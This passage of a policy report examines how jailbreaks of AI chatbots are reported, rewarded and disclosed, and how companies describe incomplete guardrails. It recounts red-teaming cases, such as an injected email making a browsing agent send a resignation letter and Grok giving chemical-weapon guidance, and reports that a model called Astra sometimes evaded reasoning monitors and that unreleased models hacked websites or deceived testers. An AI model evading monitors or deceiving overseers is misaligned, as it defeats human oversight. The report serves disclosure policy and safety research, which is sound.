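Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on severity scales for other catastrophic risks. The CJS axes would need considerable changes for biology. Anthropic's scale gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that speed up experts, and a lower score to those that help only beginners. In biology, giving a beginner some of an expert's abilities may be the greater danger, because more people could then attempt an attack. A vaccine against a new disease also takes much longer to produce than a software update that fixes a new flaw.

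The scale fits self-harm even less well. Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to encourage a distressed teenager to hurt themselves. The reply may add nothing to what is already on the internet, so its capability gain would be zero and scoring would stop. But the harm comes from the encouragement and the teenager's trust in the chatbot, neither of which has much to do with expertise. A suitable scale would have to consider who is likely to receive the answer and how vulnerable they are.

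Fake nude images harm the person pictured whether or not another program could have made them, so "available elsewhere" is a poor defence for the company whose product did. It would be more useful to judge severity by how realistic the images are, whether they show real people or children, and how many a user can produce before the company notices.

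## How can a researcher report a jailbreak, and what comes back?

A researcher's options depend on the chatbot and what the jailbreak unlocks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, but only if the finder signs a secrecy agreement. Anthropic also accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks from anyone, but doesn't pay for them. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes, and a researcher who writes to them may get no reply.

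### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a software flaw immediately and telling only the software's maker. The researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees to a time limit, typically a few months, for the maker to release a repair. Then the researcher publishes. For example, suppose a hospital's booking software lets strangers read patients' records. Publishing immediately would tell criminals about the flaw before the maker could repair it. If the researcher tells only the maker, the maker may do nothing, and its customers will never know.

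The time limit gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publication gives customers a reason to install the update. The finder also gets public credit, often the main reward.

When a flaw affects several companies, or one of them won't answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps them coordinate fixes and publishes a notice afterwards, so no single company can keep the finding secret indefinitely.

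### Where jailbreaks don't fit

One jailbreak may work on every major chatbot, which makes it hard to give all the developers equal notice before publication. In 2025, CERT Coordination Center staff alerted Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to the Inception jailbreak on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, which has the chatbot Grok, on April 8. They published on April 25, so the first five developers had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

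DeepSeek's reply also shows disagreement about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The company wrote that Inception was not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The published notice lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected", even though it also names DeepSeek among the chatbots on which Inception worked.

A time limit makes most sense when there is a repair to wait for. A chatbot developer may block the reported wording and leave close variations working, as happened with Mindgard's image prompts. A researcher who publishes after such a patch could be giving attackers a method that needs only small changes, but one who waits for a complete repair may never publish. But a patch can protect everyone without customers having to install anything, because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers.

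Staff also have trouble confirming reports. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, describe the problem at Google. When staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred tries. If it does occur once in a hundred tries and staff make 20 independent attempts, their chance of seeing it is:

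1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

For prompt injections, OpenAI avoids this problem in its public safety bounty by requiring that an attack work at least half the time. Staff who try such an attack five times then have a 97% chance of seeing it work. The rule saves a lot of work, but it rejects attacks that succeed one time in ten, which an attacker can repeat. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from 2026, calls the threshold far too high because a single success can sometimes do substantial damage.

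### What each company accepts

Paying outsiders for jailbreaks is fairly new. Anthropic announced an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, with a top reward at the time of $15,000. No tech company then had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

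Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public model, and a set of harmful biology questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, using an internal rubric.

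OpenAI uses a similar test. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found one prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced this temporary contest with an ongoing private programme that started with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

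These rewards are high for the industry. xAI lists a maximum of $20,000 for a critical flaw in ordinary software. Google's AI bounty has a top base reward of $20,000, which bonuses can raise to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay the full amount only for a universal jailbreak in one subject. A researcher who gets ChatGPT to encourage self-harm can't submit that jailbreak to the biology bounty, and OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it opened in March 2026. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but many jailbreaks have no such steps.

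Anthropic has more reporting channels than the other developers. Its general bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks, but the rules include an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* links to a public form for universal biology jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to it without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

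xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, directs researchers to an email address. Until early 2025, the bounty rules that X publishes for both companies sent them to an online feedback form instead. Meta restricts its bounties to privacy and security flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft had a comparable exclusion in its rules of late 2024, which ruled out most prompt attacks whose output only the attacker sees. That describes a typical jailbreak.

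| Channel | Jailbreaks it covers | Payment | Secrecy agreement | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal, biology, from GPT-5.6 | Up to $50,000 | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal, biology, latest guardrails | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Cybersecurity, Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, with agreed timing |
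| Anthropic's public form | Universal, biology | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Google's feedback buttons | Any harmful answer | None | None | Google says it doesn't control disclosure |
| xAI's safety email address | Any | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Meta's bounty | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Many smaller AI companies offer less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction (copying a company's model). Companies seem much more willing to accept reports of attacks on themselves or their customers than reports of misuse that harms someone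 else.

### Google's argument for leaving jailbreaks out

Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and stopping all of them may be impossible.

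Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. The company said a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that users should report such content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. The buttons record the model version and context, which staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also says fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

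Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this, since a classifier retrained on variants of one successful attack stopped most similar attacks. Google is right that no number of such repairs will make a model immune, but they are still worth making, and Google itself says it is constantly working on better protection against jailbreaks.

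The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker. If somebody jailbreaks Gemini to get help with a weapon, the victims are outside the chat, so the number of affected accounts is the wrong measure of harm. Duplicate reports are a real problem and a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but Google could still accept reports without paying for them.

Feedback buttons are reasonable for reporting one bad answer, because the user doesn't have to describe the model and its settings. They are much less suitable for reporting a technique that works on hundreds of requests. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" but found no way to explain the method, and they got no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints included a warning that Google might take no action.

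In an earlier version of its bounty rules, OpenAI made an argument similar to Google's, writing that model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and did not suit a bounty. It now pays $50,000 for some of them. The fixed set of questions solves part of Google's problem, because staff can check whether a prompt gets the model to answer all five without debating what counts as harmful. It doesn't settle whether two prompts use the same technique, but OpenAI could limit that problem in the GPT-5.5 round by paying the full reward only once.

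In 2024, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates.

### Why do the biology bounties require secrecy?

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers or who else took part. OpenAI's confidentiality terms for the GPT-5.5 round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

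Anthropic says only that the purpose is to protect the programme's confidentiality, which explains very little, but some good reasons are easy to see. The answers may contain instructions for making a biological weapon, which nobody can take back once they are public. The questions could point an attacker towards useful steps. Participants also learn how the classifiers react to many different attempts, which would help anyone planning another attack.

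Developers have some reason to keep a jailbreak secret even after patching it. If the patch blocks only the reported version, a published description helps attackers look for a variation that still works, or try the technique on another company's model. Software makers usually have a weaker argument for secrecy, because removing faulty code normally stops the old attack from working on the updated version.

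Still, these reasons don't justify hiding everything. If OpenAI announced that outsiders had found three universal jailbreaks in a year and that repairs took an average of nine days, the public would learn how well the guardrails and the repair process work, and attackers would gain almost nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and harmful answers, but want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

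They also object that the agreements may stop a finder from warning other companies. Suppose a researcher's technique gets biological-weapons advice from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If she submits it to Anthropic's bounty, she may not disclose it outside the programme without consent, and it is unclear whether she can tell Google or xAI. She would be freer to share it if she used Anthropic's public form and wrote to the other companies before signing anything, but she might lose a $35,000 reward.

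Anthropic takes the opposite position on ordinary software flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But as of May 2026, the rules of its general bounty require researchers to say nothing to third parties or the public until Anthropic gives written permission. The rules don't set a deadline for that permission, which in traditional coordinated disclosure would put pressure on the company.

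The secrecy rules also apply mostly to participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It can therefore warn other developers, which is useful, but the company also decides whether the public hears about a failure.

Strict terms may deter some people who find jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement "a lot to ask". A few online comments can't show how many skilled people stay away. Anthropic has also acknowledged that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

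### An automated reply from xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety email address. He included screenshots of very harmful answers and redacted evidence that Grok had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated response.

On its security page, xAI invites people to send reports like this one, on "prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc", to that address. X's bounty rules set targets of two working days for a first reply and ten for an assessment of ordinary security flaws, but no similar targets for model safety problems.

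This is one finder's account, and it doesn't show what xAI did internally. Staff may have read the email and changed Grok without answering. Even so, the lack of a reply is a failure, because a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish, or whether to send more evidence or warn someone else.

Even a reply from a person may not lead to a fix. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an earlier researcher who reported prompt injections to xAI and answered questions about them over several weeks. xAI then closed all the reports as "Informational", and the researcher published the findings. Mindgard and the researcher who retested Inception have made similar complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic left reports unanswered.

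Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be why some reports go unanswered. If a company records that its model helps people make weapons, victims could later use the record to argue negligence. They cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI later backed away from the bill. Its support shows a general concern about lawsuits, but not that anybody ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Ignoring an email is also a poor legal defence, since the automated reply is evidence that it arrived. It is at least as likely that small safety teams receive more email than they can answer.

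Both authors are parties to this dispute. xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, might get testing work from some of the reforms they propose. Most of their claims about bounty terms match the companies' own pages. But they go too far in saying that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreak. Anthropic already had its public form in January 2026, and its general email address accepts other kinds of jailbreak. Their criticism is fairer for chemical weapons, which the form doesn't cover, and for companies that offer only feedback buttons.

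### Legal protection and standard reports

Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually have to break a developer's usage rules, because they ask for forbidden answers. The company could close their accounts or, in theory, sue them. In 2024, Longpre and others proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing good-faith safety research or take legal action against them.

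Anthropic offers legal protection to researchers who follow the rules of its general bounty, but those rules exclude jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that it clearly covers them. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise that any company can adopt. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so someone testing a jailbreak on five companies' chatbots would need all five to adopt it.

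A safe harbour needs conditions, or any criminal caught asking for weapon designs could claim to be a researcher. Anthropic's existing rules for software flaws suggest some sensible ones, such as reporting promptly, going no further than necessary to prove the flaw, and making no threats. "No further than necessary" is harder to define for a jailbreak, because a finder may have to obtain several harmful answers to show that a technique is universal.

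*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, called for standard reports of AI flaws, which would help with the difficulties Google describes. A finder could state the exact model, the date, the settings, the full conversation, and the number of attempts and successes. If staff know that a jailbreak worked 3 times in 40, they can judge how long to keep trying, which they can't do from a screen recording of one success. A common format would also make it easier to send the same report to several companies.

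### Sharing between companies and an independent clearing house

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. Someone who finds a flaw no longer has to work out whom to contact at each company. But CERT/CC can't make developers respond, as the Inception case showed, so FLARE-AI's usefulness will depend on whether they take part.

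Companies can also tell each other about jailbreaks under an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members. This could partly make up for the secrecy agreements, because Anthropic could tell OpenAI about a jailbreak even if the finder couldn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether members share information often or rarely.

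Their most ambitious proposal is an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had verified, and outside specialists would help it grade the reports on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a temporary embargo. After the embargo, finders could publish with credit and receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish figures for each model, including how many jailbreaks people had found and how long fixes took.

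Part of this already exists at 0DIN, a bounty company whose scoring formula includes how many vendors a technique affects. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's guardrails. 0DIN can therefore pay for a jailbreak that Google or xAI wouldn't reward, but at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's top reward. However, 0DIN is a private company and doesn't have the role in notifying governments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for a clearing house.

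A clearing house would have to solve some problems that CERT/CC rarely faces with ordinary software. Its collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models would make it a target for thieves. If developers funded it, they could threaten to withdraw their money after an embarrassing publication. It would also need a rule for jailbreaks that nobody can fully repair. Publishing the prompt after 90 days might be reasonable for a jailbreak that produces insults, but not for one that produces instructions for a nerve agent. For the dangerous kind, the clearing house could publish the developer's name, the severity and the number of days without a repair, but keep the technique secret. That would put some pressure on the developer without helping anyone make the weapon.

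## How should a company describe guardrails it knows to be incomplete?

A company should name the harms its guardrails cover, give a dated test result for a particular model, and say how much work testers needed to get past the guardrails. It should also list known failures. OpenAI and Anthropic now say they don't expect to stop every attack, but that admission is of little use to readers without these details.

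Companies describe their guardrails in launch posts, help pages and system cards, and in safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. These documents stay online for months, unlike a quick reply to a reporter. People rely on them to decide whether to let a chatbot read their email, and regulators rely on them to decide whether a model needs restrictions.

### From promising improvement to admitting limits

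In July 2023, OpenAI and Google promised to keep making their models more robust, without saying whether they expected to finish. OpenAI has since become much more direct, particularly about Atlas, its web browser with ChatGPT built in. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types for the user, so the main danger is prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

Soon after Atlas came out in October 2025, users posted examples of successful attacks. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had taken measures that included a system for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns, and a logged-out mode in which the agent can't use the person's accounts (Fortune, 2025).

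Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. OpenAI had trained a language model to invent injections. The model could test a draft in a simulator, read the target's private reasoning and improve the draft before its final attempt. In one attack it found, a malicious email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

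OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out where possible, check what the agent asks them to confirm, and give it narrow instructions. Its admission that a complete fix is unlikely gives users a lasting reason to take precautions such as keeping the agent out of their bank accounts. If they expected a fix within weeks, they might wait for it instead. However, the advice also asks users to avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which is the sort of chore people want an agent to do.

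When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. This goal is more informative than a promise to keep improving because Anthropic could fail to meet it, although outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

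The same post begins by calling Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". The admission comes much further down, in a passage about cybersecurity classifiers. Both statements can be true if "safe" means the remaining risk is acceptable, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph will miss the admission.

Three days later, Anthropic warned of both narrow and universal jailbreaks in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, adding, "We stated this clearly when we released Fable 5." It had been fairly clear about universal jailbreaks, but in the launch post it mentioned "more minor jailbreaks" only in a footnote defining the terms and did not tell readers to expect them in Fable 5. Yet the government's order followed a report of what Anthropic considered a narrow jailbreak. A plain warning about narrow jailbreaks might not have changed the decision,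 but it would have given officials less reason to be surprised.

OpenAI took a similar position on jailbreaks in June 2026, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse." The company described several layers of safeguards, including classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. It acknowledged that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or multi-step attack, and said it would add newly discovered jailbreaks to its regular tests.

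OpenAI also called these guardrails its "most robust" to date, which compares them with its earlier guardrails but not with the danger the new model poses. If a new model lets through half as many harmful requests but gives attackers far better help, the overall risk may still rise. The post says how much computing OpenAI used to look for universal jailbreaks, but not how many it found. Readers had to go to the system card to learn that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, though some of those rounds may have taken place after the post.

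Google acknowledged this most clearly in 2024, when its bug bounty staff wrote that stopping every jailbreak may be impossible. All three companies have therefore done more than promise improvement, but Google admitted this in an explanation of what it pays researchers for, where few Gemini users would look.

### Six questions to ask about a statement

"Our guardrails are a work in progress" is true of every chatbot. A more informative statement answers these questions:

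1. **Which harms do the guardrails cover?** Readers also need to know which harms they don't cover.
2. **What did a test measure?** Readers need a result and a description of the test, since "significantly more robust" could mean almost anything.
3. **How much effort did an attacker need?** A technique that took an expert a week is a different problem from one that a teenager can copy from a forum.
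4. **What still fails?** The company should describe known weaknesses, including harmless requests that it blocks by mistake.
5. **Which model was it, and when?** Anthropic loosened its biology classifier two months after launching Fable 5, so part of the launch post was soon out of date.
6. **What will change next?** A date or a target lets people check later whether the company kept its word.

An imaginary company could answer all six in a short paragraph:

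> On October 1, we tested version 4.2 of our chatbot with 400 disguised requests for attack code, and it answered 12 of them (3%). An experienced outside tester needed nine hours to find a technique that worked on most of the requests. Our guardrails remain weaker in long conversations, and they also block about 2% of ordinary programming questions. We did not test requests about self-harm. We will update the classifier by December 1, rerun the same test and publish the results.

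Nothing in the paragraph would help someone reproduce the technique. Customers could decide whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable for their purposes, and reporters could follow up in December.

The table applies the questions to Google's explanation of its bounty rules, OpenAI's post about Atlas and Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.

| Question | Google on jailbreaks, 2024 | OpenAI on Atlas, December 2025 | Anthropic on Fable 5, June 2026 |
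|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | No, only jailbreaks in general | Yes, with examples such as leaked emails and unwanted payments | Yes: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation |
| Measured result | No | No | Yes: no compliance with harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques |
| Attacker's effort | No | No | Partly: more than 1,000 hours in the bug bounty, but no figure for UK AISI |
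| Known failures | No specific ones | Partly: one attack, used to improve the defences | Partly: false positives and UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Date and version | Date only | Date and product, but no model version | Yes |
| What will change | Partly: planned research grants | Partly: more testing and training, with no target | Partly: fewer false positives, with no date |

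Anthropic's statement is the most informative, but it omits the number of requests in the cybersecurity test. The company's plans were mostly about blocking fewer harmless requests and included no target for resisting jailbreaks.

OpenAI's Atlas post does worst on measurement. A business can't estimate its risk without a success rate. Suppose a firm's agent reads five malicious emails a day and obeys 1% of them:

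5 × 0.01 = 0.05 successful attacks a day, or one every 20 days

At 0.1%, it would be one every 200 days. The firm might accept one of these risks and not the other, but it can't tell from the post which is closer to the truth.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google, whose staff were explaining a bounty programme rather than launching a model. It is also based on individual statements, and a company's documents can differ a lot. For example, OpenAI published refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, but in its safety overview for the same model it claimed greater robustness without giving a figure.

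That overview does contain an unusually specific admission about another guardrail, the automated monitors OpenAI uses to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that monitoring had become harder with Astra, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Companies could report setbacks in jailbreak resistance with the same detail, stating what got worse, compared with which model and under what conditions.

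### Who benefits from candour?

Honest users benefit most from knowing what a guardrail covers. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that sorted cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. A security tester who read it could learn that the classifiers would block attempts to break into a system, even with the owner's permission, because Anthropic couldn't yet reliably identify legitimate testers. The tester could then plan to use something else.

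The list also includes activities outside the scope of these classifiers, such as scams, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of these and it doesn't consider others harmful. It doesn't say which are which, so a business worried about fraud can't tell how well Claude would resist a scammer.

A scammer who reads the list learns little more than he could by asking Claude to write a fraudulent email, and he would still have to get past any other guardrails. A company would give away much more by publishing prompts that its classifiers miss or the exact scores at which they block, so it makes sense to keep those secret and publish the scope, the test results and the dates. Even a test result can help attackers if it is too specific. A company can probably say safely that its guardrails fail more often in long conversations,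 but it would not be safe to name an unpatched trick that works in those conversations.

Admitting limits can also become an excuse. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company's defence of its guardrails included the phrase "While no system can be perfect". That would be equally true of Anthropic's Haiku model and Google's Gemini app, which performed very differently in the McGill audit, so readers can't use it to judge how well a particular system's guardrails work. OpenAI also named some protections, including parental controls and break reminders, but a list of features doesn't show whether they work.

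A company can avoid this problem by saying in advance what result would count as a failure. It might promise, for example, to delay a release if outside experts find a universal jailbreak in under 20 hours. If they found one in six hours, the company could no longer say it had always expected some jailbreaks and release the model on schedule. The company would have to set the threshold before the test, since otherwise it could choose one that its model had already passed.

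Companies that disclose weaknesses may also look worse than those that publish no outside tests, because journalists can quote the disclosures. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. This disadvantage to candid companies is a good reason to require every large developer to publish the same information.

### US law on deceptive claims

American consumer law limits what companies can say about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that never promises perfect guardrails can still break this rule if it misleads people by leaving out an important fact.

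On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy. With the marketing and internal safety documents, the agency could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

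The FTC went further on October 26, when it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Published jailbreaks were not the main reason. An investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone. But the request for documents about safeguarding practices is broad enough to cover jailbreak reports, and staff would have to explain any large gap between those reports and the public claims.

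In an earlier demand to OpenAI, the FTC asked for everything the company had told the public about its products' limitations and risks, according to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The agency also asked for any research into how well consumers understood the products. That request was sensible, because an accurate warning can still fail if hardly anyone notices or understands it.

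Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also argues that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm or repair a car "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong".

The eight states filed their own lawsuits the same day the FTC issued its demands. They alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

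Most of these accusations concern ordinary conversations rather than jailbreaks, and the courts have not yet decided whether they are true. The lawsuits still show why it matters where a company discloses a limit. OpenAI can point to long system cards that list its models' failures, but a parent who has seen an advertisement is unlikely to have read one. If a company calls its chatbot safe in a headline, it should state the main exceptions nearby.

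### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is more specific. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for new models, a transparency report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card containing the required information counts as such a report. The law also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its own framework.

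The prohibition is narrow because it concerns catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might therefore break this law, while one about guardrails against self-harm or fake nude images would probably fall outside it but still be subject to the general laws on deception.

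Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. They exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The exemption is fair to a company whose testers find nothing and whose guardrails then fail, as happened with the Constitutional Classifiers prototype and its successor. A company would find it harder to use the exemption if its staff already had a record of a working jailbreak when it announced that there were none.

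SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a jailbreak alone doesn't appear to qualify. The incidents that Mayer Brown (2025) lists include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Under this definition, California might never hear about a universal jailbreak that researchers found and reported before criminals could use it, even though such near misses are among the best evidence of how well guardrails work.

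A rule against misleading statements could encourage companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that staff may find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts at all. This is a real danger for voluntary statements. Companies could also favor vague phrases like "strong safeguards", which are harder to prove false than numbers. But large developers can't stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The law's good-faith exemption should also reassure companies that want to report uncertain results honestly.

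### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have legal duties under the AI Act. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories agree to make their guardrails robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and to report serious incidents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California instead requires companies to publish theirs. Companies may be more willing to describe weaknesses privately to a regulator, because attackers and rivals won't see the details. But customers learn nothing from a document that only the regulator reads. The two approaches could work well together, with companies publishing test results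 and giving sensitive details only to the regulator.

### How outsiders grade company documents

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

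Vague wording was a large part of the problem, because an outsider can't show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used that phrase, or "may consider," about major decisions such as pausing development. The companies also used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The researchers recommend linking each dangerous ability to a measurable standard for the guardrails. For jailbreaks, a framework might let a company release a model that can find serious software flaws on its own only if expert testers have failed to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. The number is only an example, but with such a rule, UK AISI's results could show whether a company had met its own standard.

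Several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic made such a comparison in June 2026, when it argued that its precautions made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". That may well have been true, but models can have comparable risks and all be too risky.

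The low scores don't prove that the companies' guardrails are bad, because the researchers graded what companies had written, not what they did. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score poorly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, based on public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The table shows grades for five of the nine.

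| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D |

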